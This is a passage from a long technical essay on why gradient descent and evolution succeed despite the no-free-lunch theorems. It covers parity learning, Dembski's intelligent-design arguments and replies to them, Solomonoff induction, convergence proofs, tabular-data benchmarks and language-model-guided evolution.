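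Their clearest experiment uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight possible cases, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and improved slowly under rule 54, absorbing a lot of structure. The rules are equally long, so description length could not have predicted the difference.

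Finzi and colleagues also compared real data under a fixed computing budget. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then images. More than 99% of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, looked random.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate these quantities by training neural networks. One simple estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. By the definition, parity data contain almost no randomness, since a short, fast program can compute every answer. But if a network failed to learn parity, the estimate would count the same answers as random. The estimates therefore measure only the structure that trained networks can find. They are useful for comparing data sets but cannot independently explain why networks succeed on them.

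### Small subsets and uneven bits

Parity becomes much easier when the subset is small. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three of 50 positions, so the correlations are divided among far fewer candidates. By the same bound, the informative part of the gradient can be as large as G/140.

Barak and colleagues tested many kinds of networks on strings of up to 30 bits with subsets of two to four bits. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of the trials. The error often stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. In a million runs, no network found the answer unusually early, as some would have if they were just searching at random. The gradient was gradually strengthening the right weights before the error visibly changed.

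The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits n, with an exponent proportional to the subset size k. This is close to the limit for statistical queries, which is on the order of n^k. Doubling n multiplies n^k by 8 when k is 3, but by about a million when k is 20. So gradient descent can learn interactions among a few inputs in a predictable number of steps, but that number soon becomes impractically large as more inputs interact.

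Uneven bits can also make parity easier to learn. If each bit is 1 a quarter of the time, the parity of three bits is odd in 62.5% of cases when a given one of them is 1 and 37.5% when it is 0. Bits outside the subset don't affect the parity, so a learner can find the right positions one at a time. With a subset of 25 bits, the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to less than 0.00001 percentage points.

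The limit on gradients has an exception. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches of examples and a carefully constructed initial network. Small batches help because a gradient from very few examples carries much more information about each of them than an average over many does. The result depends on the network's special design, which ordinary random initialization does not provide.

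### Supplying the intermediate steps

Kim and Suzuki showed that a transformer can learn large parities if its training data include intermediate results. They divide the problem into a tree, in which the model first computes the parities of pairs of chosen bits, then combines the results in pairs until it has the final answer. Training penalizes errors at every step instead of only at the end.

A set of 64 bits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of 32. But each intermediate result depends on just two earlier values, which form one of at most 4,371 possible pairs. The right pair correlates strongly with the result, so the gradient points to it. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is enough if the model receives the correct earlier results during training. If it has to use its own earlier results, it needs log₂ k updates for a subset of k bits (five when k is 32) and a mechanism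 that blocks later results until the earlier ones are reliable.

In experiments with 100,000 strings, a model that received only final answers learned nothing. A model that trained on the steps but had to build on its own mistakes never beat chance on the final answer. The models that were given correct earlier steps or used the blocking mechanism solved the problem.

The model was a simplified transformer with a component already designed to compute the parity of two values. More importantly, whoever writes out the intermediate results has to know the subset. The steps add data in which the hidden structure is visible, rather than helping gradient descent discover it from the original data.

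Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar effect with images. Each example was a set of pictures of sloping lines, and the task was to tell whether an even or odd number of them sloped downward. Networks that also learned the slope of each line needed far fewer training steps than networks that received only the final answer. Once the sets were large, the networks that received only the final answer made no progress.

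### What the second premise needs

The argument from structure supports gradient descent or evolution only if partial solutions to real problems improve performance. A network that has found some of the relevant features, or an organism with some of the right traits, must do better on average than one without them. The gain must be large enough to stand out from the noise in the available data or population, and the sequence of improvements must be short enough to complete.

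This condition is stronger than having a short description, a hierarchy or a high landscape correlation. For each of those properties, this section includes a problem that has it but cannot be solved by small improvements. Researchers can also check whether a problem meets the condition. The correlations between nearby words in real text meet it at short range, and so do the many uphill paths to resistance in the dihydrofolate reductase landscape, but random hierarchies without correlations do not meet it.

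## Where the structure comes from and what justifies relying on it

On many real problems, partial progress is useful. Explaining why is different from showing that we can expect it to be useful on the next problem. Even a good explanation of past success does not guarantee future success, because every explanation rests on observations already made, while the no-free-lunch theorems concern cases that nobody has observed yet.

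### Physical laws

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick proposed a physical explanation in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017). By "cheap" they mean that a network needs far fewer parameters than an arbitrary function would. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary rule for which of them show a cat would need a table with one entry per image, far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Networks with a few million parameters can still recognize cats, which Lin and colleagues attribute to features of the laws of physics.

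The fundamental equations of physics have a low order, meaning that a system's energy is a sum of terms that each multiply only a few quantities together, usually two to four. They are also local, since things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and symmetric, since the same laws hold in every place and direction.

These features greatly reduce the number of coefficients needed. Suppose the probability of a million-pixel picture depends only on products of two pixel values. There are about 500 billion pairs, each with its own coefficient. If only horizontal and vertical neighbours interact, about two million pairs remain. If the interaction is also the same all over the picture, two coefficients are enough, one for each direction.

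Lin and colleagues add that nature generates data step by step. In one of their examples, a few numbers describe the early universe. They determine how matter clumps, which determines the pattern of background radiation in the sky. A telescope then adds noise when it measures that pattern. Each step is simple, and a deep network can undo the steps one at a time.

This account would help to supply the link that Sterkenburg and colleagues find missing between a preference for simplicity and success on real data. It also fits Ivan's experiment, in which a convolutional network lost its large lead on photographs once related pixels were no longer close together. It is less convincing for data further removed from physics, because no known law with four quantities per term determines which word comes next in a sentence or who repays a loan.

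The laws of physics also permit problems that defeat learners. For example, rule 30 is a cellular automaton whose steps are local and the same everywhere, yet the language models of Finzi and colleagues made no progress on it. A computer that encrypts messages obeys local and symmetric laws too. Physics can therefore explain why learnable structure is possible and why it is common in direct measurements of nature, but not why a given problem has it.

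### Problems that people choose

People also filter the problems that learners receive. Someone who wants to predict which borrowers will repay a loan records their income and debts, not the number of vowels in their names. That choice reflects a guess about what matters, so the data are more likely to contain a learnable pattern than randomly chosen facts would be.

Selection also happens after the experiments, when researchers choose which results to publish. Suppose they try a method on 1,000 problems and it works on 100. If they publish all the successes and a tenth of the failures, the literature contains 100 successes and 90 failures, and the method appears to work on 53% of problems instead of 10%. Nobody knows the true figures for neural networks, but benchmarks that researchers kept because methods made progress on them are a poor sample of all possible problems.

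People can select learnable problems only if some exist, so their choices can add to the physical account but not replace it. Such choices also explain little in biology, since nobody chose the fitness landscapes on which evolution took place.

### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski is a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent cause. In *No Free Lunch* (2002), he used the theorem to argue that evolution cannot outdo blind search unless something has arranged for it to succeed.

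*Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2007) reconstructs Dembski's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which allows around 10^(1.8 billion) sequences. Complex creatures are so rare among these that blind search would need at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts to find one, by Häggström's rough estimate. No other search does better on average over all fitness functions. If evolution produced complex creatures, the search or the fitness function must have suited the task from the start. Dembski calls this the displacement problem, because what needs explaining has only moved from the creatures to the fitness function, and concludes that it points to an intelligence.

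Häggström agrees that blind search is hopeless and that evolution would almost certainly have failed if nature had drawn the fitness function uniformly from all possible ones, but he disputes the assumption that nature drew it this way. Drawing a function uniformly is the same as drawing its value at every point independently, as though someone rolled a die for each genotype. This is a substantive model of the world, with consequences that we can check.

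If fitness were assigned to genomes at random, changing a single letter of a working genome would be as bad as writing a new genome at random. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, so none of us would be alive. Measured fitness landscapes also contradict this model, since most have far fewer peaks than they would if their fitness values were shuffled.

In his 2005 preprint of the same name, Häggström uses a thought experiment to argue against treating the uniform average as the fairest choice for someone who knows nothing about the landscape. Biologists measure 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genotypes, with each pair far from all the others. Fitness is nearly equal within every pair but differs widely between pairs. Anyone would then expect the next pair of neighbours to have similar fitness too. Under the uniform model, however, no number of such measurements would make that more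 likely, because every fitness value is independent of the rest. The model includes landscapes where neighbours are similar, but gives them very little probability.

Some other replies to Dembski are weaker. The biologist Allen Orr, for example, objected that the theorem does not apply when fitness changes over time, but Häggström points out that Wolpert and Macready proved a version for functions that change. The theorem is irrelevant to evolution because neighbouring genotypes tend to have similar fitness, and this holds in changing environments too.

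### Why neighbouring genotypes are similar

Dembski could grant all this and still ask why neighbours are similar. Häggström answers that "like causes tend to have like consequences" throughout nature, and that science is good at explaining particular cases. For example, most single-letter mutations in humans have no noticeable effect, and biologists explain this by pointing out that most human DNA does not code for anything.

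Where DNA does code for a protein, the locality of physics helps similar genes produce proteins that work similarly, without anyone having to adjust the landscape. The enzyme dihydrofolate reductase in *E. coli* is a chain of about 160 amino acids. Replacing one letter of its gene changes at most one of them. The others attract and repel each other much as before, so the chain often folds into nearly the same shape and does nearly the same job.

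Dembski also proposed a law of conservation of information, which says that natural causes cannot increase "specified" information, the kind that fits a meaningful pattern. The biologist Joe Felsenstein examined this law in *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (2007), written for the National Center for Science Education. He scrambled a black-and-white, 10,100-pixel picture of a flower by a known rule. Anyone with the rule can reverse the scrambling, so no information is lost, but the scrambled picture no longer looks like a flower. Unscrambling it therefore increases its fit to the pattern "looks like a flower".

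Dembski avoids this result in his proof by changing the pattern partway through, from "looks like a flower" to "looks like a flower once unscrambled". Felsenstein objects that a test of natural selection has to apply one standard throughout, namely whether the DNA codes for a fit organism.

Selection can increase the specified information in a population's genes. In Felsenstein's example, a population has equal numbers of four variants of a gene, which differ at a single DNA letter. The variant with a C is 10% fitter than the others. After 84 generations, 99.9% of the population has the C, a gain of about two bits. Repeating this at many positions would add up to a large amount of specified information.

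### Is a good landscape information that someone supplied?

Those two bits came from the environment, which made the C fitter. William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks built a later argument on this kind of accounting, in papers published in 2009 and 2010. If blind search succeeds with probability p and another search with probability q, they call

log₂(q / p)

the active information of the better search. Take the earlier example of evolving a string of 100 ones. In 1,250 evaluations, blind search succeeds with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, while the simple evolutionary algorithm succeeds more than half the time. Its active information is at least 89 bits.

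Dembski and Marks then ask how hard it would be to find such a good search by chance. The probability of success, averaged uniformly over all searches, is p. If a fraction r of the searches succeed with probability q or more, the average must be at least r · q, so r can be at most p/q. For example, the chance of randomly picking a search that makes success at least 100 times as likely is at most 1 in 100. The same result holds for the landscapes that guide searches. They conclude that evolution only passes on information about the target, which must come from somewhere else.

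The inequality is correct, and selection does transfer information from the environment to genomes. But the calculation repeats the uniform average at a higher level, much like the version of Wolpert's theorem that averages over problem distributions, and nothing suggests that nature picks searches or landscapes uniformly. Active information can also arise without anyone supplying it. Suppose the rain on 1,000 square kilometres of land drains into a lake of one square kilometre. Compared with placing each drop at random, the drainage has about ten bits of active information about the lake, all of it due to gravity and the shape of the ground.

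Häggström attributes the similar fitness of similar genomes to physical regularities, but does not explain why the laws of nature are regular. Stuart Kauffman, who does not advocate intelligent design, asked in 2000 where the good fitness landscapes came from. An answer from biochemistry only raises the same question about physics. Häggström also accepts that evolution may not reach the high peaks even if similar genomes have similar fitness.

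Dembski and Marks do not explain why a uniform distribution should be the default, with any departure from it requiring a source. They must also exempt minds to reach their conclusion. By their own accounting, a designer would need as much information to find a suitable landscape among all possible landscapes as that landscape provides. They hold that intelligence can create information, but this is an additional assumption that their theorems do not support.

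### Past success and the next problem

Suppose physics and selection fully explain why gradient descent has worked so far. It has succeeded on thousands of problems, so it seems reasonable to expect it to succeed on the next one. Wolpert examines this inference with an example in which two professors, Smith and Jones, each propose a search algorithm for any objective function they are given. Smith's algorithms have usually won so far. One rule predicts that the professor who has won more often will win again, and a contrary rule predicts that the other professor will win.

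Predicting the winner is itself a learning problem, in which the inputs are objective functions and the answer is the winner's name. So the no-free-lunch theorem for learning applies, and the two rules do equally well on average over all possible worlds, even if Jones always proposes random search. Without an assumption about which worlds are probable, Smith's record gives no reason to expect more wins.

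Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. A learner faces N problems in a row, each a function from n inputs to k possible answers. We generously assume that the learner sees the whole function after each problem. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) continuations are possible. Each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them, so all functions come next equally often.

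The proof applies the earlier count again, this time to the series of problems. If we number every possible function, the series is itself a function from positions to these numbers. The count for ordinary learning then shows that the positions seen so far do not favour any value at the next position. For example, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Even if the function was f(x) = x in each of the last thousand problems, it is f(x) = x again in only one in 2 × 10²⁴ of the possible ways to continue the series.

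This matters for the view that trial and error can supply the match between a learner and its problems. McDermott is right that researchers kept the methods that worked, and evolution likewise kept the organisms that did well. But the theorem also applies to what was learned this way. A preference learned from past problems carries over to new ones only if the learner already had some preference about how problems follow one another. The same is true if we add another level, at which the learner learns how to learn from problems.

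### What the starting population decides

The toy population of Ebtekar and colleagues illustrates the role of the starting point. When the population began with equal numbers of every function, those that survived three days of selection for the function x did no better than chance on the fourth day.

Now suppose half of the initial population is divided equally among the 361 functions of the form ax + b, while the other half still contains all functions in equal numbers. In the first half, only the creatures that compute x, one in 361, survive the three days. In the other half, one in 19³ = 6,859 survives. The survivors from the first half outnumber the others 19 to 1, so about 95% of survivors answer correctly when they get a new input on day four.

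Suppose instead that the first half is divided among the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. One of them, the strange cubic from the earlier example, also gives the right answer on all three days. Its owners now make up 95% of the survivors, and they all die on any new input. Only about 0.3% of the population survives the fourth day, far below the 5.3% expected by chance. The tests and the number of survivors were the same in both cases, and only the initial population differed.

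Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started from a non-uniform population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that a small circuit can compute would have been more common from the beginning. This is a plausible physical origin for a preference for simple functions, but it does not justify the preference, because creatures that began with the cubics could give a similar account of their own origin.

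### Schurz and the comparison of accessible methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that we may be able to show that no other method of prediction available to us would have done much better than the one we use, even though nobody can show that it will succeed. He proposes meta-induction, which follows other methods' predictions and gives more weight to the methods that have done well.

A simple version shows why this works. Let each method give a probability to every possible next outcome. If the outcome that occurs had probability p, the method loses log₂(1/p) bits. We start by giving each method i a weight wᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1, and use the weighted average

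ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that method i gives to the whole sequence of outcomes x. The average is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ · νᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

loss of the average − loss of method i ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

With 100 methods of equal weight, the average loses at most 6.6 bits more than the best method, however long the sequence is. With only Wolpert's two rules about the professors, it loses at most one bit more than the better rule, even if fortunes do reverse.

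Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees for algorithms that take a model as input, this result needs no assumption about P(f) and is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Schurz adds that meta-induction currently supports relying on ordinary inductive methods because they have had the best record so far.

The guarantee behind that recommendation covers the total loss up to any point, but not the next prediction. If a method with an excellent record begins to fail, the average will at first fail with it. The guarantee is also worth little if none of the methods on the list suits the data.

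### Universal induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed dealing with the limited list by including every possible program. In Solomonoff induction, each program that makes predictions gets a weight of roughly 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. By the bound above, the combination loses at most about L bits more than any program of length L. It favours short programs at the start, but any program can come to dominate if its predictions are good enough.

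*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this idea against the no-free-lunch theorem. It assumes that functions have probabilities of the kind Solomonoff proposed, on the grounds that random problems are no more interesting than predicting coin flips. It then proves that some learner beats chance on yes-or-no questions. The learner is allowed to see the answers for all but a fixed number of inputs, say ten, and if they are all yes, it predicts yes for the rest. This works because the function whose answer is always yes keeps a certain minimum probability however many inputs there are, while functions that differ from it only on the last ten become less and less probable as the number of inputs grows.

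They call this result "extremely weak", since it needs nearly all the data and may improve on chance only slightly. They also show that a preference for simplicity can fail badly when the examples are poorly chosen, even if the true function is simple. For example, suppose the 16 strings of four bits are listed in numerical order, and the answer for each is its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight finds that every answer is 0. The simplest explanation is that the answer is always 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If a coin flip decides whether each string is shown, the learner will very probably find the right rule.

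Following Schurz, Ebtekar and colleagues ask which predictors are accessible to us, so they don't have to assume that nature prefers simple functions. They measure a predictor's accessibility by the length of the shortest program that produces it, given everything we already know. They call this stock of knowledge an information vantage point. For example, a computer connected to the internet can fetch the text of *Hamlet* with a short command, but no short command can fetch next year's sports results today, even though that file may be smaller.

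Let q stand for all the available information, and let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor with access to q. For any data x and any rival predictor μ_p with the program p, they prove that

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

Here L is the total loss in bits, and c is a constant that depends only on the choice of a basic computer. MI^q(p : x) is the information that the rival's program p contains about the data x beyond what is already in q. More exactly, it is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss on x falls when it has access to p as well as q.

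A rival can beat the universal predictor only to the extent that the rival's program already contained information about the answers. This is because the rival cannot do much better than a universal predictor given both q and the rival's program, and the advantage of having that program is, by definition, MI^q(p : x).

Suppose a program contains the results of the next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Its loss on them is zero, while M^q's is about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the bound because the program contains 1,000 bits of information about the tosses. But nobody could have written it before the tosses except by luck, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can create such information. Storing a billion digits unrelated to the data would give a program no advantage.

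This also gives them a reason to prefer x to the strange cubic. We can easily write a program that settles on x after the single example f(4) = 4. A program that settled on the cubic before seeing the other two examples would need information equivalent to all three built into it.

### Does this only assume another prior?

Wolpert objects that the work of Lattimore and Hutter "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior". Some learners do better than others under that prior, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

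The objection is correct about Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, whose conclusion is an average over the distribution they assumed. It applies less directly to the bound of Ebtekar and colleagues, which holds for every sequence x, including one chosen by an adversary. But that generality comes with a weaker guarantee. They accept that M^q may predict badly and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. The bound therefore gives no assurance that the next problem will have structure.

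Another difficulty is that complexity depends on the choice of programming language. The usual defence is that any universal language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so the choice changes complexity only by a constant. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg points out that this guarantees little for a given data set. For any fixed sequence, we can choose two languages whose probabilities for it differ by any factor we like. An extra 1,000 bits of loss hardly matters over a billion predictions, but after only three examples, whether we predict 0 or 9 next could depend on the language.

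Ebtekar and colleagues respond that any language we can use is already part of q, so a short instruction can call it up. This answers the worry that someone has picked a strange language for no reason, but the dependence on language remains. If a learner's stored information made cubics easier to name than x, its universal predictor could start out favouring them, and the same theorem would apply to it. The bound therefore supports making the best use of our vantage point, but it doesn't show that our vantage point is good.

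### The ideal predictor cannot run

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg shows this with a simple form of a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either one if they tie. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step. The predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps, whereas a program that generates the sequence would lose none.

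Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because it is uncomputable. A program can produce approximations that converge to the predictor's probabilities, but each approximation may be worse than the last, and there is no general way to tell when to stop.

One could still treat the ideal as a standard for real learners to approach, as Ebtekar and colleagues do. They cite evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, and work in which researchers trained a network to imitate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of universal language and some limits on computation. He adds that no approximation eventually learns every computable pattern, which is the property that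 made the ideal attractive.

A universal predictor with unlimited time would learn large parities and pseudorandom functions, but in practice gradient descent can do much worse on them. A proof that no accessible program does much better than the ideal predictor therefore doesn't justify relying on gradient descent. Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and data.

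### What a physical explanation adds

Sterkenburg instead accepts that any justification is conditional. Every usable learner makes assumptions, so the useful question is which kinds of data those assumptions suit. The physical account can help answer this question, but it cannot justify induction without assumptions, because our evidence that the laws of nature are local comes from past experiments. That evidence supports predictions only if we already expect those laws to continue to hold.

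If we know where structure comes from, we can predict where it will be missing, which we can't do from a record of past success alone. Häggström counts two DNA sequences as neighbours if they differ by one replaced, inserted or deleted letter. Cells translate a gene in groups of three letters. Replacing a letter usually changes at most one amino acid, but deleting one shifts all the groups after it and changes most of the protein from that point on. We should therefore expect neighbours to have similar fitness much more often when they differ by a replacement than when they differ by a deletion in the middle of a gene. Similarly, we should not expect a network that labels photographs to do as well on encrypted copies of them, however many photographs it has labelled correctly.

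## Whether structured problems single out one best method

When a problem has structure that suits gradient descent or evolution, people often add that such optimizers "converge", which can mean two things. An optimizer converges to the optimum if it reaches the best solution given enough time. A field converges on one method if researchers with very different problems all end up using it. Mathematicians have proved a lot about reaching the optimum, but those proofs give little reason to expect a single best method.

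### Reaching the optimum eventually

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, studied the standard genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of bit strings. In each generation, it recombines strings, flips each bit with a small probability, and draws the next population at random, favoring fitter strings. Rudolph proved that this algorithm never settles on the optimum, whatever the objective function. If it also stores the best string found so far, the probability that it has found the optimum approaches one.

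Both results hold because mutation can turn any string into any other. Suppose the population consists of ten copies of the best 100-bit string, and mutation flips each bit with probability 1/100. Each copy changes about 63% of the time, so all ten change in about 1% of generations, and the plain algorithm keeps losing the optimum and finding it again. Storing the best string prevents the loss. If every generation has at least a fixed chance q of producing the optimum, the chance of missing it for t generations is at most (1 − q)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. In *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*, Rudolph gives conditions under which similar results hold in other spaces.

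This guarantee holds even for functions with no structure, so it cannot ensure a fast search. In the earlier 100-bit example, the simple evolutionary algorithm needs about 1,250 evaluations. If we swap the fitness of the best and worst strings, the algorithm climbs to a string with 99 ones and then has to flip exactly those 99 bits at once. That takes about 10¹⁹⁸ evaluations on average. The algorithm still succeeds with probability one, but trying every string takes at most 1.3 × 10³⁰ evaluations. Rudolph likewise considers the guarantee of no practical interest, because one can enumerate a finite space in finite time.

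### When gradient descent is fast

Plain gradient descent lacks even this guarantee, because it stops wherever the slope is zero. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz studied a condition that rules out bad stopping points. Let L be the current loss, L* the lowest possible loss, and |∇L| the steepness of the slope. The condition is that, for some positive number μ,

½ |∇L|² ≥ μ · (L − L*).

Wherever the slope is zero, the loss must then be as low as possible. Suppose also that the slope never changes faster than at a rate β. A step of size 1/β then lowers the loss by at least |∇L|²/(2β), so each step multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most

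1 − μ/β.

If μ/β is 0.01, about 1,400 steps reduce the excess loss by a factor of a million, however many parameters there are.

Very wide neural networks meet this condition near their random starting point. In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent quickly brings the training loss of a wide enough two-layer network to zero. Let r be the list of errors on n training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Let K be the n × n table that records how strongly a gradient step on each example changes the network's output on every other. Then

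|∇L|² = rᵀKr ≥ λ|r|² = 2λL,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. This is the condition above with μ = λ and L* = 0. In a very wide network K hardly changes during training, and λ is positive as long as no input is a multiple of another.

K does not depend on the labels, so the guarantee covers random labels as well as real ones. But in 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the labels do affect how fast the network fits them. The error along an eigenvector of K shrinks faster when that eigenvector's eigenvalue is larger. Real labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels are spread over all the eigenvectors, so networks fit real labels sooner.

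Wide networks therefore train faster when the data has structure, but they reach zero training loss even without it. For narrower networks, whether gradient descent reaches zero loss may depend on structure. Adding occasional random jumps and storing the best parameters found would still restore a guarantee like Rudolph's, but convergence would be just as uselessly slow.

Zero training loss also doesn't guarantee low error on new data, as the cubic of Ebtekar and colleagues illustrates. The wide-network theorem is further limited as an explanation of deep learning because its first version requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, or around 10¹⁸ units for a thousand examples. Networks that wide also train in the "lazy" regime, which performed badly on random hierarchies.

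### The case for a single method

The evidence that methods are merging comes from practice. Image recognition, speech recognition and translation once used separate techniques that specialists designed by hand. Transformers can now handle all three. For example, a transformer can process a photograph by cutting it into patches and treating them much like words. Goldblum and colleagues cite this versatility to support their view that one preference for simplicity suits most problems. Ebtekar and colleagues add that even convolutional networks, which replaced hand-designed image features, have largely given way to models with less built-in structure.

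Some models go further and learn in context. They receive the training examples as part of their input and predict the answers to new cases without changing their weights. One trained network can then replace a separate training run for each problem. Universal induction would be the extreme case, a single predictor for every problem.

The no-free-lunch theorems allow a single method to be best on structured problems. For any fixed problem distribution P(f) and any performance measure, some method has the highest expected score, possibly tied with others. But a bank, a hospital and a physics laboratory face different distributions, and a method can have the best overall average while losing on most individual problems. The claim that methods are merging is therefore best tested in areas where specialized methods have remained competitive longest.

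### Transformers against boosted trees

That place is tabular data, such as loan records with columns for income, postcode and job title. The standard tool was gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. By 2025, neural networks had caught up on small and medium-sized tables. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets and found that the best networks did as well as boosted trees or better. Combining several models improved the results further.

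TabPFN is a transformer that learns tables in context. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, explains that all of TabPFN's training tables are artificial. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, fills the starting variables with noise, and computes the others with random functions. It then picks some variables as columns and another as the answer to predict. After training on more than 8 trillion tokens of such data, the model receives a real table with answers in only some rows and fills in the rest in one pass.

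On TabArena, TabPFN-3 won at least 80% of its comparisons with tuned and combined versions of the three leading boosted-tree systems, but only 56% of those with AutoGluon, which spent four hours tuning and combining many models, including an earlier version of TabPFN.

Those data sets split their rows at random into training and test rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, where some tasks require predictions for later dates, or for groups that are absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. It compared 11 models on 142 data sets:

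- On 50% of the data sets, models like TabPFN that arrive already trained were clearly best.
- On another 20%, at least one of them matched the best conventional model.
- On the remaining 30%, they clearly lost.

No model ranked first on more than 19% of the data sets. The pretrained models fell behind mainly on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped build the models they tested, which makes the unfavourable results more credible. However, the researchers tuned only the conventional models, and their preparation of grouped data put one version of TabPFN at a disadvantage.

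The results for large tables conflict. In Prior Labs' own test on 13 data sets, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. On the 22 large data sets in *Beyond IID*, it finished far behind conventional models. The choice of data sets may explain much of the conflict, since those in the company's test had at most 200 columns.

In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place overall on both TabArena and BeyondArena. Tuned and combined multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) still led on the grouped, time-ordered and large data sets. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the new model matched its best rivals on grouped and time-ordered data. A month earlier, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) had described the success of pretrained models on tables as a narrow replacement of specialized methods, and the new results make that replacement broader but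 still incomplete.

These results are stronger evidence that methods are converging on neural networks trained by gradient descent than on transformers specifically, because the strongest remaining alternatives to transformers on large tables are also neural networks.

They also show that models with the same architecture can have very different inductive biases. Prior Labs attributes some of the latest gains to artificial tables with more groups, columns and categories. An earlier version struggled with rapidly oscillating functions until its developers improved how the table generator handled them. The generator plays the role of P(f), because its designers choose which functions are probable and training builds that choice into the weights. For the no-free-lunch theorems, two transformers trained on tables from different generators are different learners, even if their code is identical.

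### Evolution guided by language models

Some of the best-known recent systems combine gradient descent with evolution. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites promising programs, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones are used for further rewriting. Gradient descent trained the language model, and the search over programs is evolutionary.

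The language model makes the search much easier. Most random edits would break a program, but the model's edits usually produce one that runs, so a good program is more likely to have other good programs one edit away. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve often evolves search algorithms instead of solutions. These algorithms then look for solutions with little compute, since they don't call the language model each time.

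AlphaEvolve produced a 23% faster version of a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by 1%, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

How much evolution contributes is much less clear. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other repeatedly shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring those that scored well. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent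 sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and random selection did so on six.

How people set up the problem mattered more. On one problem, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large. Hints from experts also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with hints and in one of three runs without them.

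The comparison is limited because the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem and AlphaEvolve did far better on one of the nine. That problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found 593, while none of the cheaper runs got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so its lead may not come from evolution either.

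Few developers have tested whether evolution itself helps. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget. It also cites experiments in which the ranking of search strategies reversed as the budget changed. Hybrids of language models and evolution are therefore weak evidence that evolution has an advantage of its own, though they are good evidence that the language model is only part of the method, since they also need an evaluator and repeated attempts.

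### Evolution strategies for training language models

Evolution can also train a language model directly. An evolution strategy makes N slightly altered copies of a model by adding random noise to all its weights, then scores each copy on the task. It moves the original weights toward the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

new weights = old weights + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

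Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step.

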